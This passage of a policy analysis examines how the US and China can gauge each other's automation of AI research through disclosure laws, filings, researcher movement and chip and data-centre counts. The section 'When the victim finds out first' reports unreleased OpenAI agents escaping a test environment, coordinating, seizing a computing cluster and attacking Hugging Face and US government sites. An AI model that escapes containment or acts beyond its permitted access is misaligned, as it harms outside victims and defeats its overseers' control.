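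For a foreign government, the most important information that companies omit is the gap between their internal and released models. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, published an assessment based on about 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's data and staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the assessment described three unreleased models that had finished training between July and October. The system card for Haiku 5.5, a released model, had put Anthropic's recent rate of improvement at 1.7 times its earlier rate. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure was 1.9 times, and that the difference came from including unreleased models.

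That gap is small, and METR's confidence interval (1.5 to 2.8) easily includes the lower figure. But thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the internal models rule out a single jump at Mythos with no lasting change of pace, which the released models alone could not. A Chinese analyst working only from public models in October could reasonably have told Beijing that not much had changed since Mythos.

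IFP wants companies to publish much more. It argues that leading companies in both countries probably already understand the general technical metrics, so publishing them would not shift the balance between the United States and China. It makes an exception for recent breakthroughs that foreign companies don't know about. CSET considers a two-tier system, in which companies give sensitive details to their government and a general account to the public. The US government would learn more under this system and the Chinese government would not, so the gap between what they can see of each other's progress would widen.

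### What the law makes companies report

Laws on advanced AI mostly require companies to describe how they manage risk. CSET found that California's SB 53 and the European Union's rules reveal little about how far companies have automated research.

California's law, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and a report with each new frontier model they release. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, and report critical safety incidents to it, normally within 15 days. The public doesn't see the summaries or the individual incident reports. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires a public framework and gives companies 72 hours to report an incident to the state.

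Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models publish a summary of their training data and keep technical documentation that the European AI Office can request. Companies that signed the accompanying code of practice also send the office confidential reports on their most capable models. CSET warns that the act may not cover models used only internally if that use is outside Europe. Most of the leading American companies do their research in the United States.

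Two bills in Congress come closer to covering the automation of AI research. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers to send the Department of Commerce confidential summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, would require reports on an internal model that has shown, unprompted, that it can "materially accelerate or automate" AI research. Of the provisions in the two bills, this is the closest to a legal trigger for research automation, but it would require the company only to file a report, not to slow down.

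| Rule | What the public can read | What goes only to a government |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Safety framework; report on each new frontier model | Summaries of risk from internal use; incident reports |
| New York RAISE Act | Safety framework | Incident reports |
| EU rules and code of practice | Summary of training data | Technical documentation on request; model and incident reports |
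| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Safety framework covering decisions on internal use | Summaries of risk from internal use; incident reports within 72 hours |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (proposed) | Nothing on individual internal models | Reports on internal models that can speed up or automate AI research |
| China's generative AI rules | Names of registered services | Security assessments and algorithm details |

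An American company can therefore comply with every law without telling any government what share of its research is done by AI systems. The confidential reports would still be valuable to Chinese intelligence, because an assessment of risk from internal use has to describe, at least roughly, what the internal models can do. A state emergency office may also be easier to break into than an AI laboratory. More reporting to governments would improve oversight at home, but it would also give a rival another place to steal this information from.

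Compulsory reporting could also discourage informal disclosure. Some workshop participants with government experience told CSET that companies already share information with agencies informally. A strict legal duty might lead companies to route everything through their lawyers, and agencies could get more documents but have fewer frank conversations.

### Chinese filings and share listings

China has a national registration system for generative AI, and the United States has none. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion must pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm. The Cyberspace Administration of China publishes lists of registered services. Foreign analysts can learn from these lists which services exist and which companies run them.

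The filings mostly cover what a model might say. The technical standard for them, first issued in 2024, calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions on risks such as discrimination, the disclosure of trade secrets and content that undermines socialist values. The risks it lists don't include research automation. The 2023 rules also exempt companies that develop and use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so a laboratory doesn't have to make a filing for a model that only its own researchers use.

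Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, which required them to publish accounts and describe their business in detail to investors. Zhipu reported in its prospectus that it spent about 2.2 billion yuan on research and development in 2024, around seven times its revenue. Most of that spending went on computing. MiniMax reported having 385 employees.

These numbers let an analyst track, from one set of accounts to the next, how a company divides research spending between people and machines, which CSET lists as an indicator of automation. If MiniMax's spending on compute triples while its staff stays the same size, its researchers may be handing more work to agents. The company may also be training bigger models or paying more for chips, and the accounts would not show which. DeepSeek has not listed its shares, so it doesn't have to publish comparable accounts.

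Z.ai's later fundraising provides more specific information. CNA reports that the company planned to spend about 60 per cent of the net proceeds of its $5 billion round, or at most $3 billion, on its next GLM models and its "fully self-training system". The company did not say how much would go to each. Hong Kong's rules require Z.ai, as a listed company, to report how it uses money raised from investors, but a single line in its annual report could meet this requirement.

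Chinese listings therefore give American analysts information of a kind that Anthropic and OpenAI, as private companies, had not had to disclose to Chinese analysts. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Anthropic planned to go public in November 2026. Its listing would narrow this difference.

### What Beijing can demand

The Chinese state can ask its companies for far more information than it publishes. The 2023 rules let regulators inspect a provider and make it explain its training data and algorithms. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support and cooperate with intelligence work. The state also owns 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary, and that stake came with the right to appoint a director.

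Beijing has used such power at short notice. In July 2021, weeks after the ride-hailing company Didi listed in New York, seven government bodies sent staff into its offices for a cybersecurity review. One of them was the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. If Chinese leaders wanted to know how much of Z.ai's research is done by AI agents, they could probably send officials to the company's offices within days.

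The US government can require companies to disclose information, but a company can challenge the requirement in court and a new president can withdraw it. In October 2023 President Biden issued an order under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, that required developers to report training runs above a set size. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. CSET notes that the government could use the same law again to require companies to share information privately. IFP judges that the government currently lacks the institutions to keep up with signs of full research automation.

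The Chinese government may not know what the country's AI laboratories are doing. The evidence shows that it could demand the information, but not that it has. An inspector trained to look for banned content might not think to ask whether people or AI systems design the experiments, and a company that fears new restrictions has a reason not to volunteer the answer. Rules on reporting incidents wouldn't require the company to disclose it, because a successful automated experiment isn't an incident.

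The difference in legal power would matter more if the two governments agreed to report their companies' automation levels to each other. Beijing could order its companies to produce the figures, while Washington would need a new law or voluntary cooperation. But American figures would be easier to challenge, because journalists, courts and outside researchers can examine them. For Chinese figures, Washington would have only the Chinese government's assurance that they were accurate.

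### When the victim finds out first

Companies' internal activity sometimes becomes public because something goes wrong. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company found on 20 July, a week after the attack had ended, that its own agents were probably responsible.

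The public learned the scale of the attack later still, from an independent investigation that METR's *Featured Research* list dates to 26 August. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. No routine disclosure had shown outsiders that OpenAI was running unreleased models on this scale or that they could coordinate in this way, and foreign governments found out because a victim complained.

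According to IFP, neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to disclose the incident. In California's case, this is partly because the law counts loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, and stolen data doesn't meet that test. The US government had no guaranteed way to learn about the breach sooner than anyone else.

Besides targeting Hugging Face that summer, OpenAI's agents probed US government websites, the Associated Press reported in September. It also reported that the company paused training of its latest models soon after disclosing the probing of government websites.

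Incidents like these are poor evidence of how much research a company has automated. They reveal that capable internal models exist, but a laboratory with highly automated research and good security would have none. They are also more likely to become public in the United States than in China. A Chinese company hit by a rival's agents would have to report a serious breach to the authorities, but American officials might never hear of it.

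### Do companies exaggerate or understate?

Companies' incentives may distort these disclosures. A company about to sell shares wants investors to believe that its research is speeding up, but it has a reason to sound less alarming when it writes to a regulator or assesses its own risks. METR has checked some of Anthropic's figures, which provides a partial test of their reliability.

Claims about individual productivity look inflated. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and the median respondent estimated that they could produce four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower. By October, staff estimates in informal Slack polls had risen to about twelve times for the newest internal model. METR treated these as very weak evidence, because staff answered with little effort and one person's gain doesn't carry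 over to the whole company. In May METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample and its framing, and concluded that the report did not adequately support its own argument.

Yet Anthropic also played down what such gains would mean. It estimated that its overall progress would double only if AI assistance improved productivity roughly ten times more than it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* expresses doubt that staff had become four times as productive, but offers a guess that progress would double if everyone worked about five times as fast. On that view, a fourfold gain in productivity would bring a company close to doubling its pace.

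In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up. It attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to the use of AI but stressed that this figure is very uncertain.

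METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and found that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the models of 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Even with the private data, METR could only say that this was plausible. A foreign intelligence service could read the thresholds in Anthropic's published safety policy but would not have that data.

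Anthropic's staff exaggerated their own productivity, but its public report understated how fast the company as a whole was progressing. An analyst in Beijing would have missed a real acceleration by dismissing the disclosures as marketing, but might have raised a false alarm by taking the twelvefold figure literally.

METR's check has limits. METR doesn't take payment for this work, but it relied on a benchmark index that Anthropic maintains. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may overstate real improvement. The years used for comparison may also have been unusually slow. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, defended this in a post quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details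 were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. Those others include Chinese laboratories, so Anthropic withheld the evidence that would best have convinced Beijing of the finding.

METR examined only Anthropic, so its corrections can't be applied to OpenAI or Google. There is even less basis for applying them to MiniMax and Z.ai, which also need to impress shareholders and reassure a government.

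## Researchers who move, travel and speak out

People who have worked at a laboratory can sometimes correct its public account. They remember the failed experiments, which companies seldom publish. They know whether their colleagues read agent-written code before approving it, and whether people or agents chose the experiments. A rival would need this kind of knowledge, which satellites can't supply, to check a trigger based on the share of research that AI does.

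Researchers who change jobs carry some knowledge of how their old lab worked, even if they disclose no secrets. A manager who is used to leaving forty agents running overnight will probably set up his next team the same way, and his new colleagues can guess from this how the old one worked. Li Yaqi, who studies American and Chinese AI policy at a research school in Singapore, said in CNA's *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026) that the movement of people had "kept each side legible to the other". Famous researchers may still be able to move between the two countries, but students and mid-career engineers may move less. If so, Li said, "what stops moving is the tacit layer", meaning the practical knowledge that people pick up by working together.

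### Who moves, and in which direction

Most figures on the movement of AI researchers come from one conference, NeurIPS, because its author lists are public and anyone can look up where the authors studied and work. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) used papers from the December 2022 conference, which accepted about a quarter of submissions. It counted researchers as coming from the country where they took their first degree. Of the researchers working in the United States, 38 per cent came from China and 37 per cent from the United States, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI-led US Falls Behind China in Talent Competition*.

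The 38 per cent figure is now four years old, and people often misread it. Antena 3, a Romanian broadcaster, took it to mean that almost 40 per cent of staff at American AI laboratories are Chinese. But the sample also covers universities, and someone who earned a first degree in Beijing may have been an American citizen for decades.

Two newer studies come from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) follows up a sample of authors from 2019. Damien Ma and Yang Binyi examined 10,280 authors from the 2025 conference, about 40 per cent of the total. InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026) reports their results.

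| NeurIPS authors | Based in the US | Based in China | Chinese graduates based in China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 59% | 11% | 37% | Sheehan and Zhuang |
| 2022 | 46% | 27% | 57% | InfoCom |
| 2025 | 34% | 41% | 69% | InfoCom |

Sheehan and Zhuang give slightly different figures for 2022 (42 per cent in the United States and 28 per cent in China), so small changes between years mean little. The overall shift is too large to be explained by sampling. A separate analysis by The Economist, cited in City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*, also found that nearly 70 per cent of Chinese graduates stayed in China in 2025.

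Researchers who had settled in America mostly stayed. Sheehan and Zhuang traced 100 people of Chinese origin who worked at US institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at US institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three had gone elsewhere. But among Chinese researchers who took graduate degrees abroad, the share returning home rose from 12 per cent in 2019 to 28 per cent in 2025, according to The Economist's figures in The Business Times' *归国者*. People with established American careers may be staying while newer graduates go home.

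Few researchers return to China, but those who do are often senior. Mint's *China’s best and brightest tech talent is going back to China* reports that Wu Yonghui, a former Google vice president who helped develop its Gemini models, heads research at ByteDance's AI arm, and that Yao Shunyu left OpenAI and became Tencent's chief AI scientist. The Business Times adds that a former head of reinforcement learning for Gemini joined Alibaba in January 2026. Chinese companies can learn from these people, who recently helped run American research.

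American companies have fewer opportunities of this kind. In *DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* (2026), Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart of the Hoover Institution looked up the careers of the 356 people who wrote DeepSeek's seven main papers. They found affiliations for 271, of whom 145, or 53.5 per cent, had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Because they couldn't trace the other 85, the share among all 356 could be from 41 to 65 per cent. Those 145 researchers have no former American employers or classmates who might know how they work. Another 80 had an American affiliation at some point, and most of them are now in China. Only ten of the 31 people who worked on all seven papers had spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions, so the core team may have more foreign connections than the rest.

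There seems to be no published count of Americans working in Chinese AI laboratories. Malay Mail's *Brains on the move* (2026) reports that there is no official database even of the foreign and returning scientists who move to China. The nearest substitute is a ratio from Ma and Yang's study, reported in The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). For every 30 Chinese AI researchers working in the United States in 2025, one person had moved in the opposite direction.

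The figures InfoCom reports give a rough upper limit on movement from the United States to China. About 1,800 people in the sample had a first degree from China and worked outside the country. Even if all of them were in the United States, only about 60 people would have gone the other way. Some of those 60 may work at universities, and some may be Chinese citizens who studied in America, so probably very few Americans could describe daily work at a Chinese AI company.

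All these studies also miss researchers who don't publish. Those who know most about automating AI research are working with internal models at companies that have become more secretive, so many of them may never appear in a sample of conference authors.

### Chinese limits on travel

Beijing has tightened its limits on AI researchers' travel. In 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. By May 2026, some staff at private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed official approval for any foreign trip, according to anonymous sources in The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. Officials choose whom to restrict based on their importance to the country, as well as their rank or employer.

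In late September, 黃 (2026) wrote in *怕都跑去美國？* that, according to Bloomberg, the approval requirement had been extended further to some spouses and children, even for short trips. This is not a blanket ban, and the number of people it affects is unknown.

A published regulation, in force since 15 September, separately allows the authorities to stop citizens from leaving the country if they break technology export rules and endanger "industrial or technological security", The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reports. Two Chinese lawyers, 宋 and 管 (2026), point out in *841 号令深度解读* that the regulation does not create a general requirement for approval to leave. The approvals that AI staff need therefore appear to rest on unpublished government instructions.

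China's power to stop people leaving the country may soon matter more for AI staff. In October the Commerce Ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including the source code and weights of the most capable models, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. If it takes effect, an engineer who sends restricted code abroad could lose the right to travel. The controls would not cover research that is already public, so American analysts could still read Chinese papers but would find it harder to hire or meet the people who wrote them.

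Companies have also begun to separate their Chinese and foreign staff. Manus, a Chinese AI start-up, moved to Singapore in 2025, and Chinese regulators objected that it had taken 40 core technical staff and related data. The Business Times reports that MiroMind, another company with staff in several countries, then banned its Chinese and foreign operations from sharing code and moved fewer staff between them. Foreign employees who might have learned how the Chinese engineers used agents can therefore no longer see their code.

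These limits also reduce what China learns. A DeepSeek researcher who can't attend a conference in San Diego can't ask former classmates at Google about their work, just as she can't tell an American about DeepSeek's. China can bear this loss more easily than the United States can, because so many Chinese researchers already work in America and some go home every year.

### American limits on visas and hiring

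The main American limits are on who may enter the country and work there. The US government has for years restricted visas for some Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to institutions that support China's military. Rahman (2026), in *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump*, describes newer limits on foreign workers of all nationalities. Applicants for the H-1B, a visa for skilled workers, must make their social media profiles public. The administration also suspended Microsoft, Adobe and other technology companies from a programme that helps foreign staff get permanent residence.

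The cost of hiring from abroad is unclear. Rahman reports that a federal judge blocked a $100,000 fee on some H-1B petitions and that the administration has proposed a new fee of $103,265. But Hindustan Times' *Anthropic warns Trump administration could target company employees' visas* reports that the White House extended the original fee until September 2027.

Keeping Chinese engineers out prevents them from learning how American laboratories work and taking that knowledge home. It also deprives American companies of colleagues who know China. That loss may be modest for now, because many Chinese researchers came to the United States for doctoral study and knew Chinese universities better than Chinese AI companies. It would be larger if American companies could otherwise hire experienced staff from DeepSeek or Moonshot.

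Sending foreign workers away can spread knowledge of American laboratories, which keeping them out would help prevent. The administration has proposed ending the 60-day period in which foreign workers can stay after losing their jobs. A Chinese engineer who lost a job at an American laboratory might then have to leave at once, with fresh knowledge of how the laboratory works. Chinese recruiters already look for such people. Mint reports that a Beijing headhunter quickly booked a trip to California after Meta announced in April 2026 that it would lay off 10 per cent of its staff. Khawam and Schnabel (2026) argue in *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* that companies can protect national security by vetting people according to risk, while still recruiting the best researchers from abroad.

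American laboratories also try to limit what their staff accidentally reveal. OpenAI tells employees not to wear its logo outside the office and to wipe whiteboards after use, according to a separate report in Mint. Such habits would protect a company's secrets from any outsider, including one checking whether it was keeping an agreement.

### What employees say in public

Researchers who never change jobs can still inform a rival by speaking out. More than 1,300 laboratory staff signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 letter about controlling automated AI development. Their signatures are good evidence that people inside the laboratories take fast automation seriously, but they reveal little about how far it has gone, because the total counts recruiters and research directors equally and doesn't measure technical progress.

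Resignations have the same weakness. Jacob Coxon spent three years on pretraining research (the first and largest stage of training a model) at OpenAI and Anthropic. When he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he warned that both companies were moving ever faster towards AI that improves itself, Antena 3 reports. A Chinese analyst could learn from this that someone with inside knowledge was alarmed, but not what share of the research AI did or when a trigger might be crossed.

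California's whistleblower law protects reports to the authorities and to responsible managers, but it does not give staff a general right to publish company secrets. Most of what staff disclose under it may therefore reach American officials but not Beijing. Visa policy could also discourage open criticism. In October Anthropic warned investors that the government might target its employees' visas because of the company's views on AI policy. There is no evidence that this has happened, but foreign employees who fear it have a reason not to sign future open letters.

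Chinese laboratory staff do not appear to have published a comparable letter. Most public comments come from executives and investors, and many concern chips. The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* (2026) quotes Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, as saying that the company was training its next Qwen models on its own chips. His statement helps in estimating China's compute, but it doesn't show whether people or AI systems design Alibaba's experiments. Xiaomi's Luo Fuli came closer to the subject in March when she spoke of a path to self-evolution, but she was describing an opportunity.

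Bob Chen, a venture capitalist in Shanghai, was more candid. His online post "China's AI Models Face Their Darkest Hour" circulated widely in the industry before it disappeared. The Korea Times does not say who removed it or why. A researcher who needs permission to travel has a stronger reason than an investor to avoid awkward remarks, so American analysts shouldn't take silence from Chinese laboratories as a sign that little is happening there.

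Public statements by employees, by contrast, could lead Beijing to overestimate how far American automation has progressed if its analysts relied on them alone. Worried employees write letters and resign, while satisfied ones usually say nothing.

### Old knowledge and fewer witnesses

A researcher's knowledge goes out of date quickly. Someone who left Anthropic in February 2026 would have missed the six months in which, by the company's own measure, Claude went from leading almost none of its research to leading about a quarter. A government that relied on former employees would therefore be more likely to miss that a trigger had been crossed than to conclude wrongly that one had.

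People who move are also not a random sample of their colleagues. Some returnees told the Wall Street Journal that being Chinese had made it harder for them to reach leadership roles in America, and disappointment might bias their accounts of a former employer. A vice president may know the company's plans but not how often its engineers overrule an agent.

Moving to China is not evidence of spying. An American court convicted a former Google engineer in January 2026 of stealing AI secrets for China, but many earlier cases against Chinese researchers collapsed, according to Sheehan and Zhuang. General suspicion of Chinese researchers can even increase the flow of knowledge to China. A 2023 study cited by Malay Mail found that departures of China-born scientists from the United States rose by 75 per cent after the first Trump administration began investigating researchers as possible spies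 in 2018.

As AI research is automated, researchers may become a less useful source of information. Anthropic's agents already make far more decisions than its staff could follow. If agents choose the experiments and discard the failures, the failures are recorded in logs that perhaps nobody reads, and an engineer who changes jobs takes less technical knowledge with her. Layoffs could briefly send more people to rivals, but those people would know the older way of working.

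A laboratory that once needed a thousand researchers might eventually need only ten, who would set goals and read reports. They would know less about individual experiments but would still know whether AI was doing the research. A foreign government would have far fewer people to approach, and the company could watch them more easily.

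## Chips, data centres and electricity

A laboratory that replaces most of its researchers with AI agents still needs chips to run them, and large numbers of chips are hard to hide. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) list five ways a state can look for a rival's computing power without the rival's permission: satellites and other remote sensing, energy monitoring, customs records, financial intelligence and whistleblowers. They expect these methods to reveal large AI facilities and unusual flows of hardware, power or money. They are less hopeful about detecting software-based breaches of an agreement or a determined effort at concealment.

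The paper deals with forbidden training runs and forbidden data centres. It leaves for later work how to detect forbidden uses of finished models, such as using them for AI research. Even if all five methods worked well, a state would mainly learn how much research its rival could automate.

### Adding up China's chips

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, by the analyst Aqib Zakaria, adds up the chips that Chinese companies buy legally from abroad, get from smugglers, buy from Chinese suppliers and rent in other countries. To put different chips on one scale, Zakaria divides each chip's peak speed by that of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. A chip half as fast counts as half an H100-equivalent, or H100e.

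| Source of the chips | Estimate (H100e) | Range | High end ÷ low end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 1.4 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 | 7 |
| Chinese suppliers | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 | 2 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 | 3 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | 2.7 |

China's legal chip purchases are the easiest to estimate, because the sellers are public companies that publish accounts. Nvidia also designed several chips specifically for China after 2022, so its total sales of those chips roughly equal China's purchases. Purchases of the A100, an older chip that Nvidia sold worldwide, are harder to estimate because an analyst has to guess China's share.

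H100 equivalents (H100e) are a better measure of computing power for training than for other work. China bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20 chips, which count as only 224,000 H100e because their peak speed is low. But the H20 has high memory bandwidth, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 at running trained models. Research agents run on trained models, so a total in H100e may understate how many agents China could run.

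### Estimating what smugglers bring in

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of China's compute. Epoch combined two estimates to get this total.

The first estimate starts with evidence of chips leaving the legal market. Epoch collected indictments and press investigations covering a total of almost 300,000 H100e. In the largest case, prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion of servers to a company that sent them on to China. Epoch reduced the total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then increased it to allow for undiscovered smuggling, arriving at about 530,000 H100e.

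The second estimate starts with the sellers inside China, where selling these chips is legal. Epoch multiplied the number of vendors journalists had found by the number of chips each might sell in a year, then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. This gave about 700,000 H100e.

The two results are close, but both depend on guesses about undetected diversion. Epoch assumed that investigators detect about a quarter of diverted chips, with a range of 10 to 80 per cent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Before any other correction, 300,000 detected H100e would imply a total of 3 million at a 10 per cent detection rate and 375,000 at 80 per cent. A single case can also change an estimate substantially, as when the Supermicro case became public and ChinaTalk's figure for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000.

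Trade records provide partial evidence of chip smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch considers this consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. But two countries' records of the same trade can also differ for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port.

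C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, searched for individual transactions. In Chinese government records covering about six months, it found universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million. It also traced 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. These records are strong evidence that smuggling takes place, but they cover far too few chips to help estimate how many are smuggled in total.

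### Estimating what Huawei makes

Huawei is China's largest AI chip supplier. Analysts can estimate its output from how much silicon its manufacturing partner, SMIC, can process. In 2025 SemiAnalysis predicted that SMIC's capacity would soon stop limiting production. An estimate based on that capacity alone would now be too high, because Huawei is short of another input.

An AI chip needs fast memory beside its processor, and China makes little of the best kind. Epoch AI therefore estimated Huawei's 2026 output from the memory available to it:

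- 750,000 chips with slower memory, which China can make in quantity;
- 430,000 with foreign memory that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled in by 2025;
- 240,000 with fast memory made in China;
- 80,000 with newly smuggled fast memory.

These add up to 1.5 million chips, which matches the number Huawei expected to ship, according to the Wall Street Journal. Their combined computing power equals that of about 880,000 H100s, less than 4 per cent of what Epoch expects Nvidia to produce this year. In a Hudson Institute analysis, Feith cites a lower estimate from IFP, which puts Huawei's output at 1 to 2 per cent of American production. Both estimates put Huawei far behind, but the difference between them is large relative to Huawei's output.

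Smaller Chinese suppliers publish some sales figures, and those that list their shares have to publish more. How fast Chinese chips run in practice is less certain. The H100e scale uses specified speeds, and Epoch expects Huawei's chips to run below theirs because Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's.

### Chips rented in other countries

Rented chips are the largest item in ChinaTalk's count, and Zakaria calls his estimate of them "the mother of all uncertainties". A Chinese company can use a data centre in Malaysia over the internet without any chip entering China. Zakaria started with known projects, such as a large ByteDance and Oracle cluster in the Malaysian state of Johor, and added an allowance for projects he hadn't found. He asked the four main American cloud companies what share of their computing serves Chinese customers, and none would tell him.

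ChinaTalk doubts that China can use these chips for large training runs, because sending data over long distances is slow. That seems too confident. Fortune (2025) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to train models there and take them home. With the data stored on site, the distance to China no longer slows the training.

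To check the total, Nick Corvino estimated for ChinaTalk how much computing power China's AI companies would need to train and serve their models. He also arrived at about 2.8 million H100e, without seeing Zakaria's result first. The match is reassuring but not strong confirmation, because Corvino describes his method as the less precise of the two, so the closeness is partly luck.

Estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute depend heavily on which chips are included. Excluding smuggled chips, Epoch AI found that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025. Its newer figure, which is based on customs data and includes all chips that China makes itself, is about 10 per cent. ChinaTalk's total, which adds smuggled and rented chips, is about 14 per cent of Epoch's estimate of 20 million H100 equivalents worldwide. An American official who heard only the first figure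 would think China had less than half the compute that the third implies.

### Checking the count from above

Analysts can use satellite images to compare the number of chips that China is thought to have with the buildings that could hold them. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes such a comparison for a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia.

1. Epoch looked for cooling equipment. Two of the site's three zones had enough for AI chips and the third did not.
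2. It checked whether each building was running. A satellite records different colours at slightly different moments, so a spinning fan leaves coloured smears in the image. Water vapour above the cooling towers and cars parked outside were further clues.
3. It converted the cooling capacity into electrical power, which came to 170 megawatts in August 2026.
4. It converted power into computing, on the assumption that the buildings contain Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C chips.
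5. It reduced the result because some racks are probably empty. Reports put occupancy in the district at about 76 per cent.

The estimate was 81,000 H100e, or 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest American site. The last two steps are the weakest. The same method would give about 107,000 if every rack were full and about 53,000 if half were empty. Smuggled Nvidia chips would also raise the figure, because they do more work with the same electricity, and satellite images don't show which chips are inside.

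With regular images, analysts can date changes fairly closely. Epoch judged that one building was not yet fully running on 5 March 2026 but was running by 12 May. Chinese officials also supply some information. A local government announced in September that another building had passed a completion step, and Epoch used this to predict that the building would open in December.

Finding out who uses a building is harder. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates that a second site in Inner Mongolia has 221 megawatts of power and 123,000 H100e, but says only that the chips are "possibly" ByteDance's. The two sites hold about a ninth of the chips that ChinaTalk counted inside China, and the national total has grown since then. An analyst would therefore need to find many more sites to confirm that total from satellite images.

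The largest sites should remain visible. A data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips uses as much power as a small city. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, it is unlikely that any large data centre now gets its electricity through buried lines. Infrared sensors can also detect heat from a building whose purpose is disguised.

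Wasil and colleagues outline how a state might avoid detection. It could put a data centre underground, release the heat into a large body of water, or place the building beside a power station so that its energy use attracts less notice. Shell companies could hide the payments, and chips made domestically would not appear in customs records. Some of these measures would leave other traces. For example, researchers used commercial satellite images to spot new tunnelling at China's Lop Nur nuclear test site.

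Spreading the chips out may be easier than burying them. The world had about 500 data centres of more than 10 megawatts in 2023, according to an estimate Scher and Thiergart cite. At Horinger's ratio of computing to power, a 10-megawatt site could hold almost 5,000 H100e, so about twenty ordinary-looking sites could hold 100,000. Scher and Thiergart conclude that tracking chips from the factory onwards is better than searching for buildings.

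Electricity records would help find sites too small to stand out from above. Wasil and colleagues suggest that a state could obtain grid data through espionage and use a site's electricity consumption to estimate its computing. Economists have similarly compared China's reported growth with its energy use. But estimates of computing based on electricity use are rough and may reveal only large violations.

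### Why American chips are easier to count

Public sources give Chinese analysts most of what they need to count American chips. Cloud companies report their spending to investors every quarter, and local authorities publish permits for many data centres and their power supplies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* presents a free database of chip sales, last updated in November 2026, that draws on company accounts, analysts and the press. Epoch also estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) hold 71 per cent of the world's AI compute. Its ownership data lists American owners by name but puts all Chinese companies into a single group.

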